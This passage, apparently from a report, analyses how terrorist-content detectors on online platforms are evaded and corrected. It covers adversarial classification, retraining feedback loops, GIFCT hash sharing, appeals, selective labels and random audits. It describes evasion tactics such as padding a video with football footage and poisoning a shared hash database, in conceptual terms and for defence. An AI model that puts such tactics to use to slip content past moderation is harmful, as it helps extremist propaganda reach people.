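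Many hijackers of the time wanted to reach Cuba or collect a ransom. Someone who gives up on hijacking a plane to Cuba has no obvious reason to kidnap a diplomat instead, so much of the overall fall in hijackings was probably due to deterrence alone. Substitution is more plausible for organised groups, which had a cause and several ways to advance it.

The role of the metal detectors is also uncertain. Governments introduced three measures in January and February 1973, too close together for Dugan and colleagues to separate their effects. The hijacking hazard also fell by about 48% for flights leaving airports outside the United States, which American metal detectors can't directly explain. Other countries may have tightened their checks, or potential hijackers may have had fewer successes to copy. Dugan and colleagues found that a run of successful hijackings made further attempts more likely.

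### When is a change worth its cost?

Defensive measures are meant to raise the cost of an attack or reduce its chance of success, as *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) puts it. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, applied similar reasoning to classifiers. They describe a game between a classifier, which tries to label cases correctly, and an adversary, who can alter malicious cases but not innocent ones. Each alteration has a cost, and the adversary looks for the cheapest set of alterations that will get a case past the classifier. The adversary makes them only if

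cost of the change < value of passing − value of being caught

The right-hand side is the gain from getting past the detector. Costs include any damage to the message. Dalvi and colleagues point out that a spammer won't alter an email so much that it no longer helps sell the product.

Suppose a platform's detector uses one feature, a score from 0 to 10 for how much openly terrorist language a post contains. Supporters of a banned group post 100 items a day, and each would score 8 if they wrote as they liked. For the supporters, lowering a post's score by one point has a drawback of 1 unit, in effort and lost clarity, and getting a post through has a benefit of 5 units. The detector starts by flagging anything that scores 6 or more. Whenever supporters get past it, users report some of their posts, reviewers label those posts, and the operator retrains the detector.

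| Stage | Detector flags scores of | Terrorist items score | Terrorist items flagged | Innocent items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 6 or more | 8 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Supporters adapt, at a cost of 3 | 6 or more | 5 | 0 | 1,000 |
| First retraining | 5 or more | 5 | 100 | 2,500 |
| Supporters adapt, at a cost of 4 | 5 or more | 4 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Second retraining | 4 or more | 4 | 100 | 6,500 |
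| Adapting would cost 5, so supporters stop | 4 or more | 8 | 100 | 6,500 |

The second retraining ends the evasion because another change of method would hurt supporters as much as it helped them. They now either post openly and lose their posts or leave the platform. But retraining has left the operator with 5,500 more false positives a day than at the start.

A third retraining could undo the result. Every terrorist item now scores 8, so reviewers correctly label all the flagged items scoring 4 or 5 as false positives. A model trained only on these recent labels would raise its threshold, and the supporters could go back to their first disguise. This could happen without any reviewer error, because the labels don't include the posts that the low threshold discouraged people from writing.

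Dalvi and colleagues ran a similar contest on 2,893 emails from a linguistics mailing list, of which 481 were spam. With the mildest of three penalties for blocking a genuine email, an ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while a second filter that predicted how the spammer would respond missed only 93. In a harder version that let the spammer replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the second one 164. The second filter also blocked fewer genuine emails, with one in the synonym test and none in the added-word test, against two for the ordinary filter.

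They then let the contest continue for many rounds, and it never settled. The second filter kept beating the ordinary one, but its performance alternated between two levels. The spammer would add words typical of genuine email, and the retrained filter would learn that those words now appeared in spam. The spammer then dropped the words, which made them look innocent again, and later reused them. This recurring drift came entirely from the two sides responding to each other.

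These results assume that each side knows the other's costs and gains, and that the spammer knows the exact filter. Dalvi and colleagues concede that this is unlikely in practice, and Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. The results also assume that the first training set is untainted, which rules out false reports meant to corrupt the labels. The spammer can alter only features that the filter already measures, whereas a terrorist group can switch to something that no feature covers. Dalvi and colleagues expect that such systems will always need regular human intervention, partly to add new features.

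### When does repeated retraining settle?

In the example, supporters change their posts because of the detector, and the changed posts then become its training data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) develops a general theory of this situation. A prediction is performative if using it changes the data the model later receives. This can happen without any hostility, as when a forecast of heavy traffic on one road sends drivers to another.

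Write θ for the detector's settings and D(θ) for the data that arrive once a detector with those settings is in use. Repeated retraining fits each version to the data that its predecessor brought about:

θ_next = the settings with the lowest average loss on D(θ_current)

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the detector's predictions are. A detector is stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use produces the same detector.

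The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the standard condition under which retraining reaches a single stable point:

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when the detector's settings change by one unit. A large γ means the loss rises steeply as the settings move away from the best ones, so the data determine the settings precisely. A small β means the slope of the loss changes only slowly as the data or the settings change.

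The three combine into one ratio, ρ = εβ/γ, and each retraining moves the settings at most ρ times as far as the one before. If ρ is 0.5 and the first update moves them 8 units, the next three can move them at most 4, 2 and 1, and the changes shrink toward zero. If ρ is 1.5, the limits are 12, 18 and 27, so the changes are not guaranteed to shrink. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) states the condition as ρ < 1.

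Retraining settles if people respond mildly enough to changes in the detector, but a determined opponent may respond more strongly. Suppose the supporters in the example valued getting a post through at 20 instead of 5. They would follow the threshold all the way down, one point for every point that the operator lowered it, so the updates would not shrink. Eventually their posts would contain no openly terrorist language, and the detector could no longer use this feature to separate them from innocent posts.

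An opponent with a limited budget can cause a different problem by switching abruptly. If scores could take fractional values, the original supporters would stay just under the threshold until it fell to 3, then give up and go back to 8. A tiny change in the detector at that point would move their posts by five points, which no finite ε can describe. The average shift across all the platform's posts would still be small because terrorist items are so rare, but it would be large in a training set with a high proportion of them.

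The condition can also fail because of the model. The loss must be strongly convex, which roughly means it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and a neural network's loss generally isn't. Ordinary convexity, which allows the bowl to have a flat bottom, is not enough, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's review *Performative Prediction* (2023). If the condition fails, the detector is no longer guaranteed to settle, though it still might.

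A detector that retraining no longer changes may still be a poor one. Perdomo and colleagues showed that in some cases a stable model comes close to the best available, when each model is judged on the data that results from using it. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which retraining converges on the worst possible model by that standard. The problem is artificial, and terrorism data may look nothing like it, but it is still a reason not to treat small updates as evidence of good detection. A detector may have stopped changing because it catches the same careless supporters every month, while more careful ones use methods that nobody has labelled.

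### Rejections as information, and the case for random checks

Supporters who try different spellings until one stays up are learning from the detector's decisions. Lowd and Meek study how an attacker who starts with incomplete knowledge of a classifier could reverse-engineer it. In the one-feature example, a few posts would be enough to find the threshold. Even if the operator keeps the model secret, it can't easily hide a removal from the person who wrote the post.

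Passenger screening has the same weakness. In 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which used profiles to select passengers for closer inspection. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) argued that CAPS was less secure than choosing passengers at random. Passengers can usually tell when they have been selected, so a group can learn which of its members the profile overlooks. Random selection prevents this, because a person who wasn't selected last time is as likely as anyone else to be selected next time. The argument rests on statistical analysis and computer simulation, not data on real attackers.

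The argument assumes that the profile treats the same person the same way each time, that the group has a member whom the profile overlooks, and that the group can easily find this out without attracting attention. Suppose, using invented numbers, that staff can search 10% of passengers. The profile selects 60% of attackers who don't know how it treats them, but none of those who know it will pass them. If q is the share of attackers who know, the profile selects 60% × (1 − q) of all attackers, while random selection picks 10%. The profile does better if q is below five-sixths. Chakrabarti and Strauss are therefore right about a well-prepared group, but a profile may still do better than random selection against a mixed population of attackers, many of them poorly prepared.

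An operator can also use most of its searches on people the profile selects and the rest on a random sample of everyone else, so that no passenger can count on getting through. Game theory supports some use of chance. Dritsoula and colleagues (2017) analysed a classification game in which the defender may do best by choosing at random between several thresholds. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* attributes a related result for retraining to Farina and Perdomo. An operator who updates the detector with a suitable learning method, and then picks at random from all the versions so far, gets close to a stable mixture however people respond, although a stable mixture can still be a poor detector.

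In the 2000s, police at Los Angeles International Airport used an algorithm from a doctoral dissertation to make their schedules unpredictable. James Butts, an airport police official, said in Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008) that terrorists may watch a target for 18 to 36 months, looking for patterns. He said the aim was to "minimize their belief that they can have a success here".

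Belief matters because deterrence depends on what attackers expect. Dugan and colleagues suggest that metal detectors may have worked better than an earlier tightening of screening because would-be hijackers could see them. A random check should therefore be public in its existence but unpredictable in its timing. Dugan and colleagues also give a simple rule for when a crime becomes more likely, where p is the offender's estimate of the chance of success:

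p × benefits > (1 − p) × costs

If staff search one passenger in ten, and a search always finds the weapon, the chance of getting it through, p, is 0.9. The checks then deter only people who would lose more than nine times as much from failure as they would gain from success. Arrest and a long sentence might be a large enough loss to deter some hijackers, but probably not someone who expects to die or a group that would value the publicity even from a failed attempt.

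Random checks deter almost nobody online. If reviewers on a platform with a million items a day look at 1,000 chosen at random, they have a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing any given terrorist item. To deter the poster, the loss from removal would have to be at least 999 times the gain from a successful post, but the poster usually loses only one post or one account. Random review is more useful online for measuring what the detector misses.

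### What do forced changes cost?

Improving the detector can be worthwhile even if attackers can usually find another method, because the new method is normally worse for them. Otherwise they would already have been using it. In the one-feature example, supporters gain 5 from each post when they write freely, 2 when they use the first disguise, and 1 when they use the second. While either disguise works, the detector flags none of their posts, so its recall is zero. But it still reduces the value of each post to them by 60% with the first disguise and 80% with the second.

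Some of the methods described earlier have clear drawbacks for the groups that use them. A group that moves from a public platform to an encrypted app loses the strangers who might have come across its videos. Followers have to learn an emoji code before they can read it, which slows communication and can cause misunderstandings. Replacement accounts take time to build up and advertise, and each new step is another chance for a mistake that an investigator might notice. These drawbacks are plausible, but there is little direct measurement of them for terrorist groups. The fall in hijackers' success rate on American flights is some of the best evidence that a defence made attackers less effective even when it didn't stop them trying, but most of those hijackers weren't terrorists.

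Changing methods can also get easier with practice. Once someone invents a code or a disguise, thousands of supporters can copy it. A correction that arrives months later may only affect a method that has already served its purpose.

When attackers switch to a method that suits them less well, the new method may also do more harm to their victims. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that when terrorists avoided protected buildings and attacked people instead, the number of recorded incidents may have fallen but the harm to people rose. Hijackers often released their passengers after a negotiation, but an assassination gives no chance to negotiate for the victim's life.

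## How does a reviewer's correction reach the next version of the detector?

A correction starts when somebody disagrees with the detector about one case. It can take from a few minutes to several months to change how the detector treats the next case, and supporters can keep using a disguise in the meantime. The delay depends mostly on how someone discovers the error and which part of the detector the operator changes.

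Two of the errors on the invented platform that receives a million items a day are a false positive and a missed detection. In the false positive, a shopkeeper posts about reopening her store in a town that an armed group used to control, and the platform removes her post because the classifier gives the town's name too much weight. In the missed detection, supporters of the group put 20 seconds of football in front of one of its official videos. The video stays up because the new version no longer matches the stored hash and the classifier checks only the opening.

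### How errors come to light

The shopkeeper's post may go into a review queue, but platforms differ widely in how many of their detections they send for review. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, required several companies to report how they handled terrorist and violent extremist material between April 2023 and February 2024, and published figures from their reports in *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2025).

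| Service | Automated detections sent for human review | Material found without a report from a user or flagger |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 86.4% | 95.3% |
| Facebook | 4.6% | 96.2% (news feed) |
| Instagram | 3.4% | 99.4% (feed) |
| Reddit | 66.5% | 79.4% (public forums) |
| WhatsApp | 100% | 91% |
| Telegram | 65% | 69% (public channels) |

The companies supplied the numbers, and the regulator did not verify them. Several of the numbers cover only Australian users or uploads, and the companies didn't all count the same things, so small differences between them mean little. The gap between Facebook and YouTube is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

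If reviewers at the invented platform checked a random 4.6% of its 1,090 daily flags, they would see about 50 posts, including about 46 of the 1,000 false positives. They would probably not see the shopkeeper's post. Real review queues aren't random. Facebook's system removed the highest-scoring posts automatically, so its highest-scoring mistakes were the least likely to reach a reviewer.

Platforms find errors of that kind mainly through appeals. GIFCT requires its members to be able to receive and act on appeals, and Macdonald and colleagues consider human review of appeals necessary even for hash matching, because a hash can't show whether a journalist or a supporter uploaded the file. A successful appeal is a valuable label because it identifies a detector error that nobody had noticed. But the people who appeal aren't typical of those the platform has wronged. Someone who can't read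 the language of the notice, or who is afraid of drawing attention to an accusation of terrorism, may not appeal. Supporters can also appeal against correct removals, so a reviewer has to judge each claim.

Nobody has removed the football video, so an appeal can't bring it to reviewers' attention. Someone has to notice it. On YouTube, users reported 3.9% of the violating material covered by the Australian figures, and "priority flaggers" reported another 0.8%. Ordinary users' reports often include little detail about what is wrong. According to the eSafety Commissioner, YouTube offered the category "promotes terrorism", Reddit used "threatening violence", and WhatsApp had only a general "report" option. Reviewers can use a report to find the material, but they have to label it themselves.

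Specialists usually give more information. YouTube's priority flaggers are government agencies and civil society groups with relevant expertise. The company trains them in its rules, reviews their reports first and gives them a direct line to its staff. EU law has a separate system of trusted flaggers, whose reports platforms must also prioritize, as GNI's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* explains.

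Tech Against Terrorism does similar work across many platforms through its Terrorist Content Analytics Platform, which keeps a database of web addresses linked to terrorist and violent extremist material and sends automated alerts to participating companies. Between November 2020 and January 2023, Tech Against Terrorism found terrorist content on 187 platforms, of which 78 were small or very small, according to Macdonald and colleagues. The number of small platforms is high partly because the organisation's method concentrates on them. Such platforms may have no classifier and few past cases to train one on, so an alert can give them a labelled example they couldn't have found themselves. But an alert about one address corrects only that case, so if the company deletes the file without hashing it, a supporter can upload the same file again the next day.

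Academic researchers also find material that platforms miss, but it often stays in their own datasets. GIFCT ran a workshop on turning such datasets into signals that platforms can use at a 2024 conference on terrorism and social media, according to TASM's *Panels and Abstracts* (2024). Sometimes a missed detection is discovered only after an attack, when investigators review what the attacker posted.

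### From a verdict to a label

One reviewer reads the shopkeeper's post and clears it, and another watches the football video to the end and marks it as terrorist. For a difficult case, the operator may ask a specialist for a second opinion. When companies share hashes, another company can provide that second opinion. Google told the Australian regulator that it imports every hash from GIFCT's database and then reviews whether the matching content breaks its own rules.

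The reviewer's verdict alone is a poor label. If the operator labels the whole football video "terrorist", a classifier may learn to treat football as suspicious, so the reviewer should record where the group's material begins. For the shopkeeper's post, the reviewer should note that it names the town but expresses no support for the group. The record should also include the date, the policy version and how the case arrived. Without this last detail, someone studying the labels later might mistake a set of appeals for a fair sample of removals.

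The operator also has to keep the post or video, because a classifier can't be trained on a reviewer's label without it. Privacy law and company rules limit how long platforms can store such material, so some labels can be used for only a limited time.

Restoring the shopkeeper's post and correcting its label in the training data are separate steps. Macdonald and colleagues describe a feedback loop at Facebook in which the algorithms analyse text that the company previously removed for promoting terrorism. If the training set includes automatic removals that nobody reviewed, the shopkeeper's post is included as an example of terrorism, and the next version of the detector makes the same mistake with higher confidence. A successful appeal prevents this only if the label is also corrected in the training data, and it is unclear whether Facebook made such corrections.

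### Four ways to change the detector

The operator can now add a hash, change a rule or threshold, rewrite the policy that a language model applies, or retrain a classifier. Companies seldom publish how long these changes take, so the times below are rough estimates.

| Correction | Time to take effect | The shopkeeper's post | The football video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a hash | Minutes to hours | No help, unless the platform also lists cleared items | Catches copies, and similar versions if the hash is perceptual |
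| Changing a rule or threshold | Hours to days | Clears other posts flagged for the same reason | Catches more videos that score just below the threshold |
| Rewriting a language model's policy | Hours to days | Clears posts that the model recognises as ordinary local news | May catch new disguises, if the model receives the whole video |
| Retraining | Days to months | Reduces the weight of the town's name | May catch similar edits, given enough examples |

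Adding a hash takes effect quickly, but it catches only copies that match. After the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, Facebook blocked 1.2 million copies of the attacker's video at upload within 24 hours, but had to remove another 300,000 after they were posted. Macdonald and colleagues explain that more than 800 visually distinct versions were in circulation, some edited specifically to defeat the matching. Perceptual hashes work better on edited copies, but they take more computing power to create, store and use, according to GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*.

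How many copies a new hash can catch also depends on which platform receives it. During the period the Australian regulator examined, YouTube used only cryptographic hashes, which find exact copies. The eSafety Commissioner's *Addendum to transparency report and key findings* (2025) records Google's later statement that YouTube also used classifiers to find altered versions. So a reviewer could add the football video's hash to a list and stop every exact copy on YouTube, but if a supporter trimmed one second from the end, only the classifiers might catch it.

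A wrong hash spreads as efficiently as a correct one. Macdonald and colleagues describe a poisoning attack in which someone makes an image with the same perceptual hash as a harmless image, such as a company's logo, and gets the hash added to the database. Platforms that automatically block matches would then block the logo.

Changing a rule or threshold affects every case that meets the condition, including ones nobody has considered. The operator could delete the town's name from a keyword list, which would help the shopkeeper's neighbours too. If a classifier made the mistake, the operator could raise its threshold instead. Suppose this clears 400 innocent items a day but lets through 12 terrorist items that the detector used to catch. Precision rises from about 8% to about 12%, while recall falls from 90% to 78%. The threshold can't distinguish the shopkeeper from a supporter whose post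 has the same score.

A language model can judge a post by reading it alongside a written policy. To correct the model, someone edits the policy, for instance by adding that merely naming a place once held by a banned group isn't support for the group. The change applies to the next post the model reads, without retraining. It may also work for wordings and languages that no reviewer has labelled, to the extent that the model understands them. But a small edit can have unexpected effects. For example, the new policy might also let through a supporter's fond post about life there under the group's rule. The operator should therefore test the policy on stored past cases before using it.

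Running a large model on every upload is expensive, so a platform might use one only to check posts that a cheaper detector has flagged. A better policy would then help the shopkeeper but not fix the problem with the football video, because the cheaper detector doesn't flag it and it never reaches the model.

Retraining is the slowest of the four but can make a classifier better at judging material that doesn't resemble any single stored file. One corrected post among millions of examples will barely change the classifier, so the operator needs many posts that mention the town innocently, or has to give the new ones extra weight, as Queiroz and colleagues did with their hacker-forum posts. The result is also hard to predict, because retraining may change the classifier's decisions on subjects that none of the new labels concerned. An operator who adds a hash, by contrast, knows exactly which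 file it describes.

These methods work best together. The operator can hash the football video on the day a user reports it, then use the file to help train a classifier to recognise similar edits.

### GIFCT's shared database

GIFCT's hash-sharing database is the best-documented route for a correction to pass from one company to another. Its 2.4 million hashes represent about 408,000 distinct items, or roughly six hashes per item, possibly because members hash the same item in several ways or add many slightly different copies.

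The Odintsovo attack shows how quickly new material can be added. *The Moscow Oblast School Stabbing* (Pates, 2026) reports that a 15-year-old killed a younger pupil at his school and injured a security guard on the morning of December 16, 2025. The times in GIFCT's *Perpetrator Content Incident Activated in Response to Violent Extremist Event* (2025) imply that GIFCT opened its formal response at 4:32 p.m. Moscow time, at least four and a half hours after the attack. Members had already been exchanging information, but this type of response, which allows them to share hashes of footage the attacker made, requires a formal decision by GIFCT's Operating Board. Over the next 31 and a half hours, members added about 6,681 visually distinct items, or about 210 an hour.

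So many entries from one attack suggest that altered copies create a lot of work. GIFCT decided to end its response partly based on what members told it about attempts to upload new versions. For other attacks, the database has 119,764 hashes for a 2022 killing in Udaipur, India, 99 for a 2025 stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, and 3 for a 2023 shooting in Louisville, Kentucky. The number probably depends on how widely the footage spread and how hard members looked for it.

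Most emergencies don't lead to shared hashes. GIFCT activated its incident response 14 times in 2025, but only the Pirkkala and Odintsovo activations opened the database to hashes of the attacker's footage. In the others, members mainly exchanged information.

The Odintsovo hashes covered video and images, but the attacker had also written a manifesto in Russian and posted it to two Telegram group chats, one of them for fans of a video game. Pates notes that the attacker arranged and titled its sections much like those of the Christchurch attacker's manifesto. An exact hash of the earlier document would not match the new one, but a text classifier might recognise the resemblance. Pates suggests that platforms share flags on known manifestos and perhaps check uploads for manifesto-like language.

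A correction with such a wide reach can easily cause false positives. Many members of the game's chat condemned the attack, and some of the memes they made about it mocked or disowned the attacker. A detector that learned to flag anything resembling the attack would flag those too.

Shared hashes also don't help on a platform that doesn't check them. TikTok joined GIFCT in 2025, so Karo and colleagues' remark that it wasn't a member is out of date. But GIFCT doesn't list TikTok among the members that use the database or are connecting to it. Telegram isn't listed either, and X, a GIFCT founder, left the organization in 2025.

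### What the feedback and removals reveal

Members can mark whether they agree with a hash's label and with its inclusion in the database. At the end of 2025, about 2% of hashes (roughly 48,000) had such feedback, and nearly all of it was agreement. That would be far more than enough to estimate the error rate if GIFCT had drawn the hashes at random, but members choose which ones to comment on. They may mostly confirm famous videos and leave the obscure or doubtful ones alone.

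Disagreement might also be rare for other reasons. Every participating member can see the feedback, so later opinions may not be independent of earlier ones. Members also sometimes remove a hash after another member questions it. Both the hash and the objection then disappear from the year-end figures, which therefore omit some of the errors that feedback helped to correct.

The high rate of agreement suggests that when a second company checks a hash, it usually accepts the first company's judgment. The rate doesn't measure how often the other 98% are wrong, how much terrorist material has no hash, or how often a correctly labelled hash matches an innocent image. The regulator mentions a reported error rate of one in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, a widely used image-matching tool, but a tool can match images almost perfectly and still find thousands of copies of a mislabelled picture.

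GIFCT knows that few members give feedback. A 2024 working group led by START, a terrorism research consortium, looked at the barriers, and GIFCT planned to act in 2025 on the group's recommendations for a more accurate and transparent database. But GIFCT had also put the share of hashes with feedback at about 2% at the end of 2024, so the share did not visibly improve over the year.

Members remove hashes for several reasons besides another member's objection. They may review their own submissions and find that some don't fit GIFCT's taxonomy. They may reassess an item because a terrorist group has begun to use it differently, or has stopped using it. They may also remove a hash because their retention rules required them to delete the original file.

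When a member no longer has a file, there is reason to remove its hash even though the hash still works. It is usually very hard to reconstruct an image from its hash, so if a user or another company disputes a match, the member may have no practical way to check its original decision. It also can't hash the file again with a better algorithm. But once the hash is removed, an old video may get through when supporters repost it, unless another member has hashed the same material.

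The public figures don't show how often each of these things happens. GIFCT gives 123,500 both as the number of hashes that members added in 2025 and as the increase in the total. Taken literally, that would mean members removed almost none. The number of distinct items stayed at about 408,000 for two years running. That is hard to reconcile with thousands of new items from Odintsovo unless members removed others or GIFCT counted the two totals differently.

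### Does the correction enter training?

Published descriptions of this feedback loop tend to be vague about retraining. The eSafety Commissioner writes that a reviewer's decision "can be fed back into the system", which describes what the technology allows, not what any company does. Meta says in general terms that its technology learns from human decisions, but this doesn't establish that a successful appeal against a terrorism removal becomes a training example, or how soon. GIFCT presents feedback on hashes as context for members' own enforcement decisions, not as training data.

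In its answers to the regulator, Google gives more detail about two other routes. YouTube takes some of the phrases, codes and hashtags it looks for from material that reviewers have confirmed as terrorist or violent extremist, so a reviewer's decision can lead to a new detection rule. Google also uses human evaluators to train systems that recognise "borderline" videos, which don't quite break the rules, so that YouTube recommends them less. Neither statement shows that the shopkeeper's successful appeal would change the classifier that removed her post.

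### Testing and release

Suppose both labels do reach the training data. The operator trains a new version on everything labelled up to the end of November and tests it on cases from December. Testing on later data matters because the detector will have to classify posts written after its training ended. If the operator instead set aside a random fifth of all the cases for testing, edited copies of the same video would end up in both the training and test sets. With 800 versions of one video, as after Christchurch, the test would partly measure how well the detector recognises videos it was trained on.

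One weakness of a test on later data is the small number of true cases. If reviewers find 50 terrorist items in the December sample, and the old version catches 45 while the new one catches 47, the difference could easily be luck. The operator can also keep a permanent set of past mistakes and check that each new version gets them right. These cases have to stay out of the training data, or the new version could pass by memorising them.

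The next step is to run the new version alongside the old one without letting it act on anything. Suppose the old version flags 1,090 items in a day, the new one flags 1,050, and 1,000 of these are flagged by both. Reviewers need to read only the 140 items on which the two versions differ. They find that 2 of the 90 items flagged only by the old version are terrorist and 88 are innocent. Of the 50 flagged only by the new version, 5 are terrorist and 45 are innocent. The new version therefore catches three more terrorist items and makes 43 fewer false flags. This comparison takes little of the reviewers' time, but it can't detect terrorist items that both versions missed.

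The operator may then let the new version make real decisions on 1% of uploads. That is 10,000 items a day, of which about 11 would normally be flagged and only one would be terrorist. If the new version flags 200, the operator will notice within hours and can switch back to the old version. But if it has stopped recognising a whole type of propaganda, a trial of this size could run for weeks without anyone noticing.

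Returning to the old version also restores its errors. The shopkeeper's next post about the town may disappear again, while the football video stays blocked if the operator added its hash on the first day. So it makes sense to keep the quick corrections in place until it is clear that the retrained classifier works without them.

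## How can an operator find out what the detector is missing?

Suppose supporters of the armed group adopt a new disguise, and the detector's recall on the invented platform falls from 90% to 60%. The day's million items still include 100 terrorist ones, but the detector now misses 40 of them instead of 10. It still flags about 1,000 innocent items, so the total number of alarms falls from about 1,090 to about 1,060, or by less than 3%. Nobody is likely to notice a drop of about 30, because chance alone would typically move the daily count by about 33.

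If reviewers check every alarm, they'll see precision fall from about 8% to about 6%. But the same drop happens if recall stays at 90% and supporters post less.

| | Terrorist items posted | Flagged | Missed | Alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 100 | 90 | 10 | 1,090 | 8.3% |
| Supporters adopt a disguise | 100 | 60 | 40 | 1,060 | 5.7% |
| Supporters post less | 67 | 60 | 7 | 1,060 | 5.7% |

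Reviewers see the same counts in the last two situations, although the first is a serious failure and the second is a quiet period. To tell them apart, someone has to look at items the detector did not flag.

### Selective labels

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which the correct answer is known only for the cases somebody chose to examine. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes it as a kind of blindness caused by past decisions. The older medical term is verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. Doctors order the definitive test mostly for patients who already look ill, so they don't find out how many of the others have the disease. Content moderation has the same problem, and *From Biased Selective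 Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists it among the affected fields, along with hiring, lending and child welfare.

Let Y* be the correct answer for an item, with 1 for terrorist and 0 for innocent, and let Z be 1 if somebody examined the item and 0 if nobody did. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the label on record as

Y = Z × Y*

An item that nobody examined gets a 0, whatever it contains. So if the operator uses passed items as training examples of innocent content, the 40 misses are mislabeled. They are only 40 labels in a million, but they may include every example the operator has of the new disguise.

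The operator could instead train only on the 1,060 flagged items. At best, the new version would clear all 1,000 false positives and still flag the 60 terrorist items. Precision would be 100%, but recall would still be 60%. Reviewing flagged items can measure precision but not recall, and retraining on them alone teaches the model only about the kinds of material it already flags.

The usual way to correct an unrepresentative sample is to give more weight to the kinds of cases that reviewers rarely saw. If they examined one in ten posts of some kind, each post they examined counts ten times. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that standard corrections like this often fail for selective labels, even if the data contain everything relevant to the decision. These corrections require what *Identification and Inference* calls strict overlap, which means that every kind of case has some chance of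 being examined. A detector with a threshold violates that condition because reviewers see none of the items that score below it, which leaves no examples to weight.

User reports supply a few labels from below the threshold, but they do not meet the second condition, that labels are missing at random among items that look alike in the data. A user who watches the football video to the end sees something that was not in the classifier's input, so reported videos are much more likely to be terrorist content than unreported videos with the same score.

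### When the search follows earlier finds

Feedback from selective labels can also distort where people look. The clearest mathematical treatment, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), concerns ordinary crime. It studies software that uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols.

In their model, one officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B, and an urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day the system draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime, the system adds another ball of the colour it drew. In the simplest version, the system doesn't record crime in the other neighbourhood that day.

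If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the share of patrols sent to each settles at a value that depends on luck and on the balls the urn started with, so the shares don't reliably show that the rates are equal. If the rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, the system eventually sends the officer to B every time.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. By those estimates, the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents should have split the patrols 56.7% to 43.3%. The model eventually sent all of the patrols to the first neighbourhood.

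Residents' reports help a lot, because people can report a crime whether or not an officer is there. When reports and crimes found by officers are weighted equally, the formula in the paper gives the first Oakland neighbourhood about 60% of patrols, which is still wrong but far better than 100%. This assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much there is, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that residents don't.

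Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some of the crimes found in places that police visit often. If police go to A 90% of the time, the system ignores 90% of the crimes they find there, but only 10% of those they find in B. On average, this has the same effect as weighting each crime found by one divided by the chance that police looked there, a method from survey statistics called Horvitz–Thompson estimation. When they applied the correction to a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing program, its predictions fluctuated around the correct split but remained noisy.

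Only part of this carries over to terrorism detectors. In the urn model, a day without a crime adds no ball, so visits that find nothing have no effect. A classifier does get labels from its false positives, and training on them makes it less likely to flag the same thing again, so it won't necessarily flag more and more of whatever it already flags most.

The closer parallel is how an operator assigns staff. If it divides reviewers between Arabic and Kurdish according to how many terrorist items each team found last month, and the Arabic team finds more partly because it is larger, that team will grow and the Kurdish team will shrink even if the amount of Kurdish propaganda stays the same. User reports would reduce this effect, as residents' reports do in the model, but people who follow a pro-Islamic State account in Kurdish are unlikely to report it.

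The repair works in the model because each neighbourhood still has some chance of being visited. An operator has to create a similar chance by having people review some of the items the detector did not flag.

### What a random audit costs

An operator can estimate recall with a random audit, in which people review randomly chosen cases, including ones the detector passed. On the invented platform, the detector now passes about 998,940 items a day, of which 40 are terrorist, so reviewers would have to read about 25,000 passed items for each miss they found.

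Labelling 25,000 items at 30 seconds each would take more than 200 hours. Some material takes far longer. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022) estimate in *Learn to Adapt* that in cybersecurity, labelling even 0.01% of a stream of more than a million samples a day would keep analysts busy for eight hours. That is about 100 samples a day, and at that pace 25,000 would take 250 days.

An audit that finds nothing also gives the operator some information, provided it is large enough. If m is the share of passed items that are terrorist, the chance of finding none in n random reviews is (1 − m)^n. To rule out a given m with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5%:

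(1 − m)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ about 3 / m

With m at one in 25,000, the operator needs about 75,000 reviews without a single miss.

A detector that is working well would often fail this test. At 90% recall it still misses 10 items a day, and an audit of 75,000 items would find at least one of them about 53% of the time. Telling 90% recall from 60% takes a larger sample. In 200,000 reviews, the operator should expect about two misses at 90% recall and eight at 60%. If it treats five or more misses as a warning, it will raise a false alarm about 5% of the time and overlook a real fall to 60% about 10% of the time. Spread over 40 days, the audit requires 5,000 reviews a day, and by the end supporters may have switched to another disguise.

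Reviewers' mistakes matter more when they look for items the detector missed than when they work through the review queue. If they wrongly label one innocent item in 10,000 as terrorist, they will make two or three such mistakes for every real miss they find. A second person should check every item they label as terrorist, which takes little work because there are so few.

The work a purely random audit takes depends on how rare the misses are, not on the size of the platform. If one upload in 500 to a small file-sharing site that supporters favour is terrorist content, and the detector has 60% recall, about one in every 1,250 items it passes will be a miss. A couple of reviewers could find several of these in a week. On a very large platform, a purely random audit is probably worth running only at a low level over a long period.

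### Cheaper places to look

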